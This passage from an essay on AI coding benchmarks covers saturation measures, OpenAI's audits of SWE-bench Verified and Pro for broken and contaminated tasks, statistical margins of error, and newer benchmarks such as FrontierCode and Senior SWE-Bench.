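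To measure saturation, they took the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and compared it with the gap that chance might produce:

- *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
- SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*)
- saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The index is near 1 when the top models' scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart.

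Akhtar and colleagues also tried their index with three models instead of five, which makes it easy to apply to SWE-bench Verified. Chen's three scores from late 2025 give 0.94, or very high saturation. The top three in June 2026 were Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, which give only 0.54. By this measure, the benchmark became less saturated as scores approached 100%, because new models had moved well ahead of the others. They allow for this, and use the term "stagnation" when scores cluster well below the maximum.

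Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and the number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. But the effect of size is partly built into the formula. If Verified had 50,000 tasks instead of 500, the same three scores from late 2025 would give an index of 0.56 instead of 0.94.

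Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference to how long a benchmark lasted, though only four benchmarks had secret questions. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference. Benchmarks built by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, but this is only suggestive because the groups differed in age overall.

The analysis did not include launch scores, so it can't show whether Press's main advice works. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives some reason for doubt. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, and the benchmark could not have started in Press's range. It still lasted about two years, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *are ai benchmarks doomed*. That is about as long as SWE-bench, which started at 2%.

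GPQA's makers paid experts to review one another's questions and to check that specialists in other fields found them hard. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* argues that even this approach no longer works, because models now do well on short text questions that are easy to grade. It suggests adding images, longer tasks or answers that are harder to grade, all of which take more time and money.

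## Automatic grading, low cost and a single score

Answers that are harder to grade may keep a benchmark useful for longer, but they conflict with Press's advice to grade automatically, keep runs cheap and report one number. This advice helps developers use a benchmark as a target. A team that tries a new training method every few days wants to know each time whether the score went up. Human graders couldn't keep pace, and two might disagree about the same answer. El Filali and Bedar describe graders written in code as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle. Experts judge better but cost so much that teams mostly use them to check cheaper graders.

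Wei gives similar advice and says he can't think of a great test without a single-number metric. He admires HELM, a project that scored models on many qualities, but thinks its first version had far too many metrics. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, is one of his favourite benchmarks, and he blames its limited uptake on how hard it was to run. Some tasks required the probabilities a model gave to set answers and others required written answers, so users needed two kinds of software. It also had too many subsets, some of them very long. This is one researcher's experience, but the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* similarly argues that the qualities of a benchmark multiply, so high cost or difficulty of use can cancel out all its other strengths.

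A single number is also easy to advertise. Cognition could announce the share of SWE-bench that its agent Devin had resolved, and a table of forty results would have attracted less attention.

### What a run costs

SWE-bench is cheap to grade. The current harness runs each task's tests in a Docker container, a sealed environment with the right versions of the project and its dependencies. In its *SWE-bench Verified* runs, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's history after the date of the issue so that the model can't look up the human fix. The tasks are independent, so a team with more machines can finish sooner.

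Most of the cost comes from running the model. An agent resends the whole conversation with each new call, so the total text processed grows with the square of the number of calls, as Epoch AI notes. If each step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes 100 steps processes about four times as much as one that takes 50. Repeated runs add to the cost. If each attempt cost one dollar, one run of SWE-bench Verified would cost $500, and 64 runs, the number OpenAI used in its audit, would cost $32,000.

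Building good tasks can cost more than running them. In AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Heiner gives a hypothetical estimate in which engineers spend 60 hours on each of 1,000 coding tasks at $250 an hour. The total is $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks as models improve. SWE-bench avoided most of this expense by reusing old tests, but programmers had written them for another purpose.

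### How tests misjudge a fix

A programmer writes a test for a pull request to check one particular change, so the test may check for details that another correct solution would not share. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. A model might reasonably make the setting work, but the maintainers had decided to retire it. The test checks for a warning in the exact words they had settled on in a discussion that the model can't see.

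A patch can also pass the tests and still be one the project wouldn't want. METR had maintainers review patches that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. A rejected patch isn't necessarily incorrect, since maintainers also care about style and how easy the code is to maintain. But a patch that somebody has to rewrite saves a programmer much less work than one that can be merged as is.

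### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove the unfair tasks. It hired 93 developers who knew Python, and they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task.

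They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other problems too, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which it admits was probably too many. About 540 remained. To make a set of 500, OpenAI kept as many of the most time-consuming tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so OpenAI had not simply selected the quick ones. The figures imply that GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of the tasks the developers had rejected, so many of those tasks were unfair but not impossible. This distinction became important in OpenAI's later audits.

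### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to early 2026, the top score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem the engineers found.

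They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution might not have. For a task from pylint, which checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the issue did not request. One pull request to SymPy fixed three faults. The model receives the report of one, and the tests cover all three.
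- Another 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of Verified. Chen cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 5% to 10%. The two groups may have defined "flawed" differently, but even the lower estimate is larger than the gaps between the leading models.

Wei describes reaching a similar point with Natural Questions, a benchmark he had used for years. He stopped using it once GPT-4 was good enough that an answer marked wrong was more likely to be due to a mistake in the answer key than a mistake by the model.

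OpenAI also looked for contamination, which is when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

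For a broader check, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and used it to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. A second model rated how much each had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't leaked the answer in the strongest cases. All three tested models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the fix for a task when given only the task's identification number.

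This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. One clue is that Claude Fable 5 scored 95% in June 2026. It failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It might have remembered the fixes or guessed the missing details from the surrounding code. In both cases, the extra points are weak evidence that it is better at fixing ordinary bugs.

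### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its February check had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified. In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro too, and it described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI used AI agents to examine the code and run tests for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody checked the other 445 tasks in this way, so the true share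 could be higher.

As with Verified, some tests were too strict and some instructions left out requirements. Other instructions were misleading. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%.

Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 of which are broken. If the model can't pass any of the broken tasks, it has solved 60 of the 70 sound ones, or 86%. If it has passed all the broken tasks, because the tests are too lenient or it has memorized the fixes, it has solved only 30 of the 70 sound ones, or 43%.

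The real figure must lie in between. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could not have happened if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. The leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Excluding those tasks would raise a score of 60% to between 71% and 79%. The top score fits the 15% estimate better than the 24% one, unless models had memorized answers.

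Broken tasks can affect the ranking because some models pass them while others fail. A developer gains an advantage if its model has memorized more fixes or is better at guessing what a maintainer named a function, and that advantage isn't visible in the single score.

### How precise is one number?

Even a benchmark with no broken tasks is only a sample of the work it represents. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 80%, this is 3.5 percentage points either way on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 1.6 on the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench, and 4.5 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. It would be 2.5 on 1,000 tasks, the minimum Wei recommends. Using fewer tasks to save money therefore makes small differences in score harder to detect.

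Comparing two models task by task can be more precise, because both attempted the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the comparison. On Verified's 500 tasks, a one-point lead is five tasks. If one model alone solves 30 tasks and the other alone solves 25, the standard error of the lead is about √55/500, or 1.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. In the most favourable case, the models disagree on only five tasks and the same model solves all five, but equally good models would still produce a result that lopsided one time in sixteen. A one-point lead from one run each therefore can't meet the usual 5% standard of significance.

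A larger lead can show that one model is better than another. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares two models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. The margin of error on each score is up to about nine points, so the two ranges overlap. But GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and worse on 22, and equally good models would very rarely produce such an uneven split.

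Luu still considers the result useless for choosing a coding agent. Only four of the tasks that separated the models were in Rust, which Luu often uses agents for, and only one of those resembled Luu's work. More runs wouldn't solve this, and more tasks would help only if they were closer to what Luu does.

### Publishing more than an average

Chen gives the example of two models that both score 50% on Verified, one by solving the easy tasks and the other by failing a few easy ones and solving some hard ones. He wants benchmark makers to publish results by difficulty.

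An average score also hides how reliable an agent is. El Filali and Bedar consider an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at rebooking a flight. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. An agent like this could average 70% on a benchmark, but so could one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A user could learn to trust the second agent with certain jobs, but would have to check everything the first one did.

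Two benchmarks from November 2026 add such details. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests agents on office work from seven business functions and argues that separate scores for each function reveal patterns that the overall score hides. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) measures how much agents benefit from written instructions called skills. Its score depends only on whether a program accepts the result, but it also records why runs failed and reports results for every task, so readers can see where a skill made an agent worse.

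SkillBuffBench's approach answers most of the complaint against Press. A benchmark can provide one headline number for quick comparisons of models and detailed results for people who want to understand that number. The detailed results are less certain, though, because each is based on fewer tasks. If OfficePrism's extended set of 420 tasks were split evenly among the seven functions, each would have 60 tasks, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of nearly 13 points either way.

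### FrontierCode

Other benchmark makers have tried to grade more of what programmers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition that grades patches by whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. At Heiner's rate of $250 an hour, their time would cost at least $1.5 million.

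The maintainers turned their standards into a list of criteria for each task. A patch that fails any of the criteria marked as blockers scores zero. A patch that passes all the blockers gets a weighted score that also covers criteria such as style and readability. A program checks what it can, including whether the patch changes unrelated files. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. An AI model judges readability and design.

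Another model can edit the hidden tests to match the agent's choice of names and wording, so that they don't reject a correct patch over a name. The people who wrote each task also tried to cheat their own grader with a bad solution, then wrote a good but unusual one to see whether it would pass.

In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. FrontierCode rejected it because the lines would go to different places if somebody later changed where warnings are printed. A careful reviewer might well object for the same reason.

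FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to meeting Press's test of usefulness. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, slightly above the range of difficulty Press recommends, but 51.8% on all 150. Scores on the 50 hardest tasks also have a margin of error of up to nine points.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't easily run the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination and offers to evaluate other companies' models itself. Keeping the tasks private also makes its accuracy claims hard to check. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they apply the figure to bad patches that pass and in another to all grading errors.

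### Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks, half of them public, and uses shorter instructions than SWE-bench Pro. Snorkel AI compares a 549-character message about a database fault with a Pro task that has 5,888 characters of instructions, including the names of the functions to write. Short instructions are more natural, but they leave the model free to design the solution in ways that tests written in advance can't cover.

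For tasks that add a feature, a validation agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore writes new tests for each solution, following a recipe from an expert. Snorkel AI checks each recipe by running the agent three times on the reference solution and three times on unchanged code. It keeps the task only if the agent accepts the reference and rejects the unchanged code every time. Using the agent adds a median of 11% to the time and 6% to the text the model has to process.

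This method helps when a good solution has an unexpected form, but it can't fix a task description that omits something essential. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on automatically built coding tasks and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All 5 wrong verdicts rejected patches for lacking details that the task description had left out.

Senior SWE-Bench reports two scores. The basic solve rate counts patches that pass the fixed tests and the validation agent. The "tasteful" solve rate, which determines the ranking, also requires a patch to satisfy a rubric, follow the project's practices, be less than twice as long as the reference solution and compare well enough with it in quality. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a tasteful solve rate of 39.3% and has a basic solve rate of 61.8%. Claude Opus 5 has a slightly higher basic rate, 62.1%, but a tasteful rate of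 only 34.7%.

Luu objects to both the cutoffs and the judge. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines, compared with 61 in the reference, and it would have failed with one more line. On another, Claude Opus 4.7 failed with code that looked equivalent to the reference but spread one expression over several lines.

Luu also had an agent use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the public patches from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten more times. The verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time. Fewer than half as many patches passed when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. Snorkel AI now says it averages scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Averaging can't make the cutoffs less arbitrary, but it may mean that Luu's test overstates how inconsistent the current system is.

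By Press's standards, Senior SWE-Bench gains natural instructions at little extra running cost, and anyone can run the public half. It loses most of the consistency that makes automatic grading attractive, mainly because it judges taste. Since the validation agent makes the short instructions practical, Snorkel AI could keep them and use the basic solve rate as its headline score. But the best models already pass more than 60% of the tasks on that measure, so it would leave much less room for improvement.
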